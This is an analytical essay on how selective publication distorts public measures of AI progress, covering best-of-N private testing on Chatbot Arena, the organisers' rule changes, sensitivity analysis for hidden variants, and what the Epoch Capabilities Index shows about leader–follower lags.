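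A change in which results developers publish can make the gap between leaders and followers appear to narrow even when nobody's ability has changed. If developers at first withhold only results below 0.5, the standard deviation of published results is 0.52. If they later also withhold results above 1.5, it falls to 0.28.

The table compares several combinations of cut-offs, all applied to the same developers.

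| Results that developers publish | Share published | Published average | Published standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.5 | 31% | 1.14 | 0.52 |
| Below 1.5 | 93% | −0.14 | 0.88 |
| Between 0.5 and 1.5 | 24% | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Between −1.5 and 0.5 | 62% | −0.36 | 0.53 |

The spread shrinks in every case, but the average can move either way. A lower cut-off raises the average by removing weak results, and an upper cut-off lowers the average by removing strong ones. With cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5, the lower one removes 69% of results and the upper one only 7%, so the published average is far too high. With cut-offs at −1.5 and 0.5, the upper one removes more results, so the field looks weaker than it is.

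The lower cut-off hardly matters for estimating the strongest model's capability, because dropping weak models does not change the best published score. An upper cut-off can only reduce that score. If twelve developers are drawn from this distribution, there is a 56% chance that at least one is above 1.5 and so missing from the public record. A record with cut-offs at 0.5 and 1.5 could make the typical developer look too strong and the leading developer too weak.

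Selection on results also distorts estimates of how much capability developers get from inputs such as computing power. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992), a review of the field, gives the example of a researcher who studies the effect of education on income using only people who earn less than $15,000. Highly educated people enter the sample only if they earn unusually little for their education, so schooling appears to raise income less than it does. If AI developers withhold their strongest models, the published models that used the most computing power will tend to be weak for the amount they used, and extra computing power will seem to add less capability than it does. Selection can make an effect look too large or too small, however, and Winship and Mare caution that the direction of the error is predictable only under certain conditions.

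### Why corrections are hard to apply

Heckman (1979) described the most widely used statistical correction for selection in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* and applied it to women's work. A researcher can observe wages only for women who have jobs, and those women may differ from the rest in ways that also affect pay.

In the first step of the method, the researcher estimates each woman's probability of working from the characteristics of women with and without jobs. The researcher then uses this probability to calculate how far the unmeasured influences on a working woman's decision to take a job probably differ from the average. In the second step, the researcher adds this difference to the wage equation as an extra variable, which accounts for the part of the wage pattern that selection produced.

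The first step requires data on women without jobs, which a labour survey includes. The equivalent for AI would be a list of trained models, published and unpublished, with some facts about each, such as the computing power used. Outsiders have no such list, but when a developer announces a model and withholds its score, they can at least count the missing result. Winship and Mare call a sample censored if it includes the cases beyond a cut-off but not their exact values, and truncated if it omits those cases entirely. The sample is truncated when developers drop models or keep them to themselves without announcing them.

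The method also usually needs a variable that affects whether a result appears but has no direct effect on the result. Without one, the correction depends entirely on an assumption about the mathematical shape of the selection process, which Winship and Mare say researchers can rarely justify. It is hard to think of a good variable for AI. A company that is raising money has more reason to publish, but the money also buys chips, which affect how capable its systems are. A law that required some developers to publish all their scores would work better, if those developers were otherwise similar to the rest.

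The assumption of a normal distribution is another weak point. Winship and Mare report Arabmazar and Schmidt's calculations of the error that results when this assumption is wrong. The error is minimal if 75% of the cases are in the sample. At 50% it is substantial for truncated samples but not for censored ones, and below 50% it is substantial in almost every case. In the false-convergence example, only 24% of results were public. There are also few leading AI developers, and Winship and Mare cite work suggesting that the correction may be no more accurate than ordinary regression in samples of about 50.

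Studies of job training have let researchers partly check these corrections by comparing corrected estimates with the results of randomised experiments. The corrected estimates came closer to the experimental results than uncorrected ones did, but they often still differed substantially and changed with the variables the researcher put into the first step. Winship and Mare conclude, "Infallible models for sample selection bias do not exist", and advise researchers to state their assumptions and present results from several methods.

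A different approach is to estimate how likely each possible result is to be published, then correct for it. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) does this for research in economics and psychology, using systematic replications or collections of studies on one question. In the simplest version, if a quarter of all results at some level are published, each published result is counted four times. This could help with weak AI results that are published only occasionally. If no results above a certain level are published, the method fails above that level because there is nothing to multiply.

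*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, tests directly for selective reporting of AI scores. It compares nine recent benchmarks for which at least one of eight large developers had published a score with ten for which none had. If developers trained for particular tests or reported only flattering ones, models should look more capable on the first set. They did, but only by 0.12 units, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large. This is mildly reassuring about which benchmarks developers choose to report, although with so few benchmarks the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The test also cannot detect selection in which models have public scores at all, because every model in the data had them.

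## Experiments on selecting the best of several hidden variants

Developers choose which benchmarks to report and which version of a model to report on. A company preparing a release usually has several candidates from post-training. If it scores them all privately and publishes only the best score, that score will on average overstate the model's ability. Researchers can study this kind of selective disclosure directly by entering several versions of their own model in a public ranking.

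### Why the best of several scores is too high

A test score is partly luck. The same model would score slightly differently with other questions or other judges, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. A single score is as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of several scores is probably too high, because the variant that earned it was probably lucky.

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, and the random errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed. On average, the highest score will exceed the variants' true ability by 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points if the standard error is 10. The table gives the excess for other numbers of variants.

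| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | Excess in points, if the standard error is 10 | Chance that the best score clears a level 10 points above true ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 29% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 12 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 | 82% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 | 99% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 | over 99% |

The excess grows slowly after the first few variants, but it can matter a lot near a capability level, as the last column shows. A model that is 10 points below the level has a 16% chance of scoring above it in one test, but if the developer tests 27 such variants, at least one is almost certain to score above it. The earlier calculations of reporting rates assumed that nobody falsely claims to have reached a level, but a developer that tests many variants can make a false claim without knowing it is false.

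The best of 27 scores varies only about half as much as a single score. If several equally able developers each publish their best of 27, their scores will therefore be closer together than single scores would be, as well as about 20 points too high. If only one developer tests 27 variants and the others test one each, that developer will appear to lead by about 20 points.

In practice variants differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. Suppose the variants' true abilities average 1200 with a standard deviation of 10, and the standard error of each score is also 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 scores averages 1228, but the variant that earned it has an average true ability of about 1214. Half of the 28-point gain is an improvement that users would notice, and the other half is luck. With four times as much test data, the standard error falls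 to 5. The best score then averages 1222 and the chosen variant's true ability averages 1218, so the developer picks a better model and overstates its ability by about 4 points instead of 14.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known evidence of this practice comes from Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their battles, and one with a 20-point lead wins about 53%.

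In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million battles, 243 models and 42 model providers from January 2024 to April 2025. To find hidden variants, they also collected about 5,800 battles from the Arena between January and March 2025. They identified 27 anonymous variants from Meta, which was preparing to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Meta had 16 more variants on the Arena's separate leaderboard for models that read images. The start-up Reka had one variant on the Arena, and academic laboratories had none.

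The count covers three months, and outsiders never saw the variants' scores. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice was older, because the model at the top of the leaderboard had changed so quickly. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and another Google model took first place a day later. They argue that a company could hardly top the ranking twice in a week unless it was testing several variants at once. This evidence is circumstantial, since a large company may have two models close to completion. But it is also what one would expect if rival developers kept selecting variants until one scored just above the current leader.

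Singh and colleagues then simulated the practice. They created imaginary variants with an average score of 1200, generated battles between them, estimated scores with the Bradley-Terry model and recorded the highest. The main text of the revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants. A summary box still gives about 100 points for 10 variants, probably left over from the first version, so 50 is the better figure. In a further simulation, a developer whose models were weaker on average overtook a rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted only one.

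If the simulated scores were roughly normally distributed, a gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. Whether the gain should count as inflation depends on how much of this spread came from luck rather than real differences in quality.

The live experiments used real votes. In March 2025 the researchers, most of whom worked at the AI developer Cohere, entered two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model without telling the organisers they were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other developers' models between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been strong candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

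The identical copies' scores had error ranges of roughly 20 points either side, so the ranges overlapped widely. If these were the usual 95% ranges, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, only slightly less than the observed 17, and publishing the better score would add about 6 points on average. The experiment therefore confirms that luck alone can move a model several places, but it does not show an unexpectedly large effect.

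The ranges for the two 32B versions also overlapped, but models with overlapping ranges can still differ in quality. On the same assumption, two equal models would show a gap of 38 points or more only about 3% of the time, so the voters probably did prefer one version to the other. A single pair is weak evidence of how much variants differ in general.

The study criticised some of Cohere's competitors, and Cohere had been submitting its own models to the Arena since March 2024. Singh and colleagues disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than closed models did. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to check their interpretation carefully, but most of the battle data were public.

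### The organisers' reply

The organisers responded in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* (LMArena was the Arena's name at the time). They objected most strongly to the claim, in the first version of the study, that private testing could add 100 points or more. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that the original simulation drew scores at random from a normal distribution and recorded the largest, without generating any battles. The gain therefore depended entirely on the spread the researchers had chosen. The revised simulation does generate battles, which answers part of this objection.

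The organisers ran their own simulation, based on real Arena data, in which a developer submitted 50 identical models and each received 3,000 votes. The best score was about 11 points too high, which agrees with the table above. The best score among 50 equal variants exceeds their true ability by 2.25 standard errors, so an excess of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5, and 27 variants would give an excess of about 10 points. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes. At 1,000 votes, the minimum the Arena now requires to list a model, the best score among 27 variants would be about 17 points too high.

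LMArena added that the excess disappears as new users vote. The winner's earlier luck does not affect new votes, so they do correct the score, but how quickly depends on whether the old votes still count. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing with an 11-point excess, adding 2,000 new votes leaves the combined score about 7 points too high. It takes 27,000 new votes in total to reduce the excess to about 1 point. Discarding the old votes removes the bias at once, but the score is less precise until enough new votes arrive.

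Their other main argument was that the study treated real differences in quality as bias. If one variant is truly better than the others, testing is meant to identify it, and in LMArena's words, "A good benchmark should help people find the best model." This is right for customers, provided they get the variant that won. However, anyone using the leaderboard to compare developers still needs to know how many variants each one tried. If two companies are equally good at training models, but one tests 27 variants and the other tests one, the first will probably publish a better model and may seem to have a technical lead.

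The organisers also denied giving large companies special treatment. They said that a public policy had covered pre-release testing since March 2024, that any provider could submit variants as far as capacity allowed, and that they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, including those on the image leaderboard. Singh and colleagues regard the permission to test many variants in parallel as an unstated policy that only some providers knew about. The published counts don't show which providers knew. But the organisers did not dispute that Meta tested many variants, and LMArena confirmed that it published results only for models that became public.

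Luck probably adds 10 or 20 points to a heavily selected score, less than the first version of the study claimed. Such a gain would still matter in the crowded parts of the leaderboard, where four models scored between two identical copies that were 17 points apart. The strongest remaining criticism is therefore that readers aren't told how many variants a developer tested and how many votes each one received, so they cannot correct for the gain.

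Private testing also gives developers data. Singh and colleagues report that they collected 5.9% of users' requests with one variant and 19.4% with three. They also trained a model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions designed to resemble the Arena. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that this does not establish a gain in human votes, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI model as the judge. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that a developer could make its model better at pleasing the Arena's visitors without making it much better at anything else. Fresh votes from the same kind of visitor would not reveal this.

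### The Arena's rules now

Singh and colleagues asked the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit how many private variants each provider could test at once, suggesting a maximum of three. The organisers adopted neither proposal. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (September 2025) states that all providers may test several variants before release. The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows this, subject only to the system's capacity. The organisers send a variant's results privately to its developer and then remove the variant from the site. The developer can also withdraw a variant before the test is complete.

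In their reply to the study, the organisers promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 additional votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the label they introduced on 18 September 2025 covers any model that they tested anonymously before its release, and marks its score as "preliminary" until the model has enough fresh votes. This is broader than the promise because it applies even if the developer tested only one variant, but the policy does not specify how many votes are enough or whether the earlier votes continue to count.

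Arena's organisers can restrict a score to later votes. On 12 July 2026 they recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four leaderboards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. Arena gives no reason for the change, so it is not evidence that anyone had selected among hidden variants. But routinely scoring models only on votes cast after their release would remove the effect of lucky private scores.

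Arena sells evaluations to developers, according to its *FAQ*, so it has a commercial interest in how it treats them. A rule that forced developers to publish every failed variant might drive some of them to test elsewhere. Outsiders would then lose access even to the anonymous versions they can try now.

### When the tested version is not the released version

In early April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which immediately ranked second on Chatbot Arena. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were puzzled because Maverick did not seem better than models with lower scores.

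The score belonged to a different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. The organisers explained this in a statement reproduced by the software developer and writer Willison (2025). They said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and that its reading of the policy did not match what they expected from providers. They published more than 2,000 of the battles and promised to add the version that the public could download.

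Testing one model and releasing another causes a different error from best-of-N selection, and more votes do not remove it. A million votes on the experimental Maverick would have produced a very precise score for a model that nobody could download. The score was evidence that Meta had trained a model that voters liked that much, but not that it had released one.

The organisers later wrote a rule for this. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April that year, lets a developer have a model listed shortly before its public release if the developer publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. The developer must also confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the organisers find a difference, they remove the model until they can retest it. The September 2025 policy had no such requirement.

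The organisers rely partly on the developer's word to enforce the rule, because they cannot inspect the weights of a closed model. They could check for differences by testing the public version under another name and comparing its score with the original's. But a small change in the model would be hard to distinguish from chance, because the scores of two identical copies can differ by 17 points.

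### How many hidden variants a lead can withstand

Outsiders usually do not know how many variants a developer tested, so they cannot subtract the expected excess. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, ask how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. Robert Rosenthal proposed a similar approach for scientific journals in 1979, when he calculated how many unpublished null results would overturn a published finding.

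The statistic z is a developer's lead over one particular rival on a fixed benchmark, divided by the standard error of that lead. If the developer tested only one model, z must exceed 1.64 to pass the usual 5% test.

Yang and Chen then suppose that the developer tested k variants, none of them truly better than the rival. A large lead is most likely to occur by luck if all k variants are exactly as good as the rival, so they calculate how often the best of k such variants would show a lead of at least z. If the probability is 5% or less, the lead still counts as evidence that the developer has at least one variant better than the rival, although not necessarily the one it published.

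The probability depends on how alike the variants are. Versions of one model tend to get the same questions right, so each extra version adds less new luck than an unrelated model would. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two variants, and b the correlation between a variant's score and the rival's. Two variants' leads over the rival then have the correlation

r = 1 − (1 − ρ) / [2(1 − b)].

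The probability that the largest of the k leads exceeds z is the average of

1 − Φ[(z − √r × H) / √(1 − r)]^k

over all values of H, where H follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. H stands for the luck that all the leads share, and Φ(x) is the probability that a variable with the same distribution is below x. Once H is fixed, the leads vary independently, so the kth power gives the probability that all of them stay below z. If the variants' scores are perfectly correlated, the developer has in effect tested one model k times on the same questions, and k makes no difference.

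Finally, they find the largest k for which the probability is no more than 5%, and repeat the calculation for different values of ρ. The resulting sensitivity curve shows how many hidden variants the lead can withstand at each assumed degree of similarity. When some variants are more alike than others, ρ must be the lowest correlation between any two of them. An average could hide one unusual variant among many near-copies, and that variant would give the developer an extra chance of a lucky score.

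Yang and Chen use Meta's 27 variants as their standard example. With b = 0.5 and the values of ρ they consider, 27 correlated variants require the same margin as 5 to 19 independent ones, which is a lead of about 2.3 to 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.64.

These figures are for benchmarks with fixed questions and do not carry over directly to Chatbot Arena, where Meta did its testing. Two identical copies of a model should score almost the same on the same questions. On the Arena, different visitors compare them with different opponents, which is why Cohere's identical copies scored 17 points apart. Similarity between variants therefore protects much less against lucky scores on the Arena.

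### Which correlation to use

The curve is useful only if the assumed correlation is realistic, and an obvious way of measuring that correlation can overstate it. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open-weight models, gave each model the simple average of its scores on six benchmarks. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested them on two of those benchmarks. Pooling all the questions and checking how often two variants got the same ones right gave a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between the variants' average scores, which the leaderboard would use to rank them, was only 0.46.

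The difference arises because the benchmarks vary in size. MMLU has 14,042 questions and dominates the pool, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319. But the leaderboard weights the two benchmarks equally, and luck affects scores more on a small benchmark, so GSM8K accounts for 91% of the luck in the average. The variants' correlation was 0.94 on MMLU and 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these by each benchmark's share of the luck gives 0.91 × 0.40 + 0.09 × 0.94, or about 0.45, close to the measured 0.46. Using 0.90 instead would make the variants seem nearly identical and greatly underestimate the effect of choosing among them.

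Even this result depends on treating each question as a separate random draw. If MMLU's 57 subjects are the random draws instead, MMLU contributes much more luck and the correlation of the average score rises to 0.92. The typical correlation also varied with the training method. It was between 0.42 and 0.58 in the families that Yang and Chen made by training on worked examples, but 0.81 in one that they made by training on preferences between answers. An outsider who does not know how a company produced its hidden variants has little basis for choosing between these values.

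### Most narrow leads fail before any correction

Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models from different providers on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of the pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to pass the 5% test, even assuming its developer had tested only one variant. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors.

The exact order of models with similar scores therefore carries very little information. Hidden selection could explain why a developer moves up a few places among such models, but so could luck alone. This does not mean that the rankings were wrong in 391 cases, or that the leaderboard could not separate its top models from its weakest. Neighbours are the hardest models to tell apart, and many of the comparisons overlap, because the same model can be the leader in one and the follower in another.

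For the three leads that passed, the result depended on the assumptions about hidden variants. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. That lead could withstand 13 hidden variants if the correlation between variants was 0.42, and 17 if it was 0.56. Yang and Chen had to estimate the standard error and the correlation with the rival from the winner's own results, which selection may have distorted. Allowing for this reduced the numbers to 7 and 8. The lead could withstand 27 variants only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.85. In every family they measured on comparable scores, at least one pair of variants had a lower correlation.

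The third-placed model's lead did not hold up with as few as three hidden variants. The second-placed model was too similar to its rival for the method to give a result at the assumed correlations, but its lead passed a cruder correction that assumes nothing about similarity. On the leaderboard's second version, the fourth-placed model led by 3.01 standard errors, which held up with 27 hidden variants under every adjustment in the main comparison. A large enough lead can therefore be convincing even if outsiders know little about how the developer chose its model.

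None of this shows that the developers on that leaderboard tested hidden variants, and Yang and Chen don't claim that it does. Their method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores. A developer that tests a few variants, studies the results and trains new ones to do better on the same benchmark can gain more than the curve allows for. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators either ask developers how many variants they had and request a record of when they fixed the set, or retest the chosen model on data that wasn't used to choose it.

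## What the public record of model releases shows

Companies choose which models to release, which versions of them to release, and when. The most discussed pattern in their releases dates from early 2024, when several companies' best models seemed to have stopped at the level OpenAI's GPT-4 had reached a year earlier.

### The models that gathered at GPT-4's level

In *The GPT-4 Generation*, Romero (2024) asked why the best AI models had all gathered around one level of intelligence, and why that level was GPT-4's. He put Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's new Claude 3 Opus in the group, and thought Mistral Large and Meta's forthcoming Llama 3 might belong there too. He judged Claude 3 Opus only slightly better than GPT-4 across benchmarks.

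Scores compiled since then support him. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one number per model. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, released 352 days later, scores 126.5. No model released in between scored higher than GPT-4, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this stretch a record run. By the end of August 2024, six companies had a model between 125 and 130.

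| Company | Best ECI score by end of August 2024 | Best ECI score by mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 129.1 | 161.7 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 155.2 |
| Mistral AI | 127.5 | 142.5 |
| Google | 127.2 | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | 125.3 | 156.4 |

Two years later the same six companies were 20 points apart, or about 7 without Mistral. Some of that gap was to be expected. The six are in the table because they were close in 2024, so they were likely to move apart regardless of why they had been close.

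A point on the index also took longer to gain in 2024 than it does now. Epoch AI finds that the top score rose by 6 points a year until the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and by 14 points a year afterwards. At those rates, the 4.7 points between the six companies in 2024 equaled about nine months of progress, and the 7.3 points between the five without Mistral in 2026 equaled about six. The leading companies were therefore not unusually close in time in 2024. Their scores were close because the field was moving slowly, so a company that was most of a year behind still scored near the leader.

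### Selection and its rivals

Selection could have produced the cluster if companies dropped models that fell short of GPT-4 and held back models that went well beyond it. But many public models scored just below GPT-4, whereas a strict lower cut-off would have left few. Epoch AI's table lists 38 models released from January to August 2024. None scored above 130, twelve scored between 125 and 130, eight between 120 and 125, and seven between 115 and 120.

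Several of those weaker models, such as Microsoft's phi-3 series, were small, and nobody expected them to match GPT-4. But Mistral Large, which Romero had considered for the GPT-4 class, scored only 121.0, and Claude 2.1, which Anthropic released in November 2023, scored 118.3. At least two companies therefore published important models that were clearly weaker than GPT-4. The count does not rule out a looser form of selection, because the table would omit any large model that a company abandoned.

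An upper cut-off is harder to test. The top score was 130.0 in the summer of 2024 and rose to about 137 in September, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. The jump could be explained by a new training method or by the release of a model that OpenAI had held back for months. The table lists release dates but not training dates, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

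If Epoch AI's estimates of training computation are even roughly right, companies with very unequal resources can build models with similar scores, particularly when the later company benefits from better methods. Similar chips and data may explain some of the close scores. Scores roughly follow computing power for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model of mid-2024, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. But xAI's Grok 4 used more than seven times as much computing as GPT-5 and scored three points lower, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 with less than a sixth of the computing used for GPT-4. Epoch AI marks its figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

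Copying is another possible explanation. A company can train its model on a rival's answers, hire the rival's staff or read its papers. Followers should then come close to the leader's score soon after a release, but seldom pass it. The months after o1 fit this pattern. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1 scored 139.7 five weeks later, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February 2025, so companies' scores had clustered again, this time around o1's. Catching up quickly does not prove copying, however, because the followers may already have been working on the same method. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses how a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai could match the leading public American models, and the simplest explanation it offers is that Z.ai is very good at its work. Copying GPT-4 also cannot explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than anything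 OpenAI had released by June 2024.

The tests could have caused the cluster, because once several models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores bunch together even if their abilities differ. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era. If a ceiling had caused the cluster, harder tests should have separated the 2024 models. The ECI includes many harder tests and the models' scores are still close, which is evidence against this explanation but does not rule it out. A very hard test cannot separate two models that both score near zero, and older models may never have taken the newest tests.

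Finally, late entrants may have aimed at GPT-4 because it was the known standard, and released their models once they passed it. Their scores would then lie just above GPT-4's, and their release dates would be spread out. The record fits this explanation fairly well. Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 beat GPT-4 by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and came out between February and July 2024. But OpenAI, the leader, had no need to match its own old model, and its newer releases, GPT-4 Turbo in April and GPT-4o in May, beat GPT-4 by only 1.4 and 2.6 points. Aiming at GPT-4 cannot explain OpenAI's slow progress, though a decision to hold back stronger models could.

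The scores are also too imprecise to show whether the models lay just above GPT-4, as they would if companies had aimed at it, or were scattered on both sides of it, as would be expected if the companies had similar resources. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, which contains the best scores of all six companies. The public record would also look the same whether a company trained its model until it passed GPT-4 or abandoned every model that didn't. Telling these cases apart would require the scores of abandoned models and the dates on which the released ones finished training.

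Later releases rule out a technical barrier at GPT-4's level. Mistral has since gained 15 points, and every other company in the table has gained at least 26.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

Because so much of this evidence comes from one index, its rules matter. Epoch AI currently fits it to 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The method comes from the paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark as

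1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer fits C, D and a to all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable values of C, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Epoch AI adjusts the raw scores before the fit. On a test with four possible answers, guessing earns 25%, so 25% becomes zero and 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark contains known errors, the best achievable score counts as 100%. The original version of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, had a 40% error rate, so a raw score of 30% becomes 50%.

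Many models have several scores on one benchmark, because testers ran them with different amounts of thinking time or through different hosting companies. Epoch AI uses the highest score to capture the upper end of what the model can do. As with hidden variants, this favours the models with the most scores. Epoch AI lists at least five settings for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, while many models from smaller companies appear once.

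Epoch AI drops any model with fewer than four benchmark scores, because the estimate would be too uncertain, and excludes models released before 2023. The four-score minimum has the largest effect on which models appear. It is statistically sensible, but it removes both obscure models from small companies, which few people test, and models that developers keep private, which almost nobody outside can test. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which Epoch AI lists as unreleased, has no ECI score. The September 2026 table also omits Gemini Ultra, one of the three models that Romero's question was about, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations in spring 2026. The published data do not include the reason for each absence.

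The missing leaders matter most for measuring lags, because without them every follower appears closer to the frontier than it is.

### Which benchmarks reach an announcement

Developers also influence the index through the benchmarks they report. Epoch AI runs 13 of the index's 59 benchmarks itself and takes scores for another 32 from outside leaderboards. The remaining 14 rely on scores that developers published. Most of these are older tests, such as MMLU and GSM8K, so developers' choices probably matter most for models from 2023 and 2024, when the cluster formed.

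A company can mislead readers of an announcement without publishing anything false. Suppose a new model and its rival are equally good on average over ten benchmarks, and the new model's lead varies from one benchmark to the next with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the company publishes only the six most favourable comparisons, its model will appear to lead by about 2.4 points on average. The rival could make its own model appear ahead in the same way.

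The index partly corrects for this effect because it adjusts for benchmark difficulty. A developer gains only by skipping benchmarks on which its own model does worse than its general ability would suggest, not those on which every model does badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a difference of two or three months between reported and unreported benchmarks. That difference may be due to chance, but a real effect of that size would be large relative to a lag of four months. If followers chose their benchmarks more selectively than leaders did, their choices could hide a good part of such a lag.

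A developer can also improve its public results without omitting any, by training its model to score highly on well-known tests. Epoch AI considers this a plausible reason that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see.

### Lags measured by release date

Outsiders can use the index to estimate how many months one group of companies is behind another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI identified the best open-weight model available, then found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that model. The average lag was four months, and the corresponding difference in scores was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, published in October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

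The estimated lag of open-weight models depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index to each sample. It used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's main estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

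The lag for Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, depends on whether small score differences count. The model scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was the first model to pass that score, with 153.5 five months earlier, so the lag was five months if any difference counts. If 1.9 points is too small to count, Kimi K2.6 matched Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag was a little over four months, measured from OpenAI's release of the stronger GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025.

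The score difference supports the longer estimate. At 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months to gain.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. This estimate uses a simpler rule than the four-month estimate for open-weight models, treating two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two estimates describe much the same competition. The difference between them reflects different rules and different years, and does not show that Chinese companies trail other makers of open-weight models.

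The Chinese estimate is also becoming dated. When it was made, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. In Epoch AI's later table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with a score of 157.3, a level American models had first passed about four months earlier, in early March.

### Cyber tasks

Estimates of hacking skills come from different tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

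On the short tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, which may have made them look slightly weaker than they are.

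The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that the strongest closed American models were still significantly more capable.

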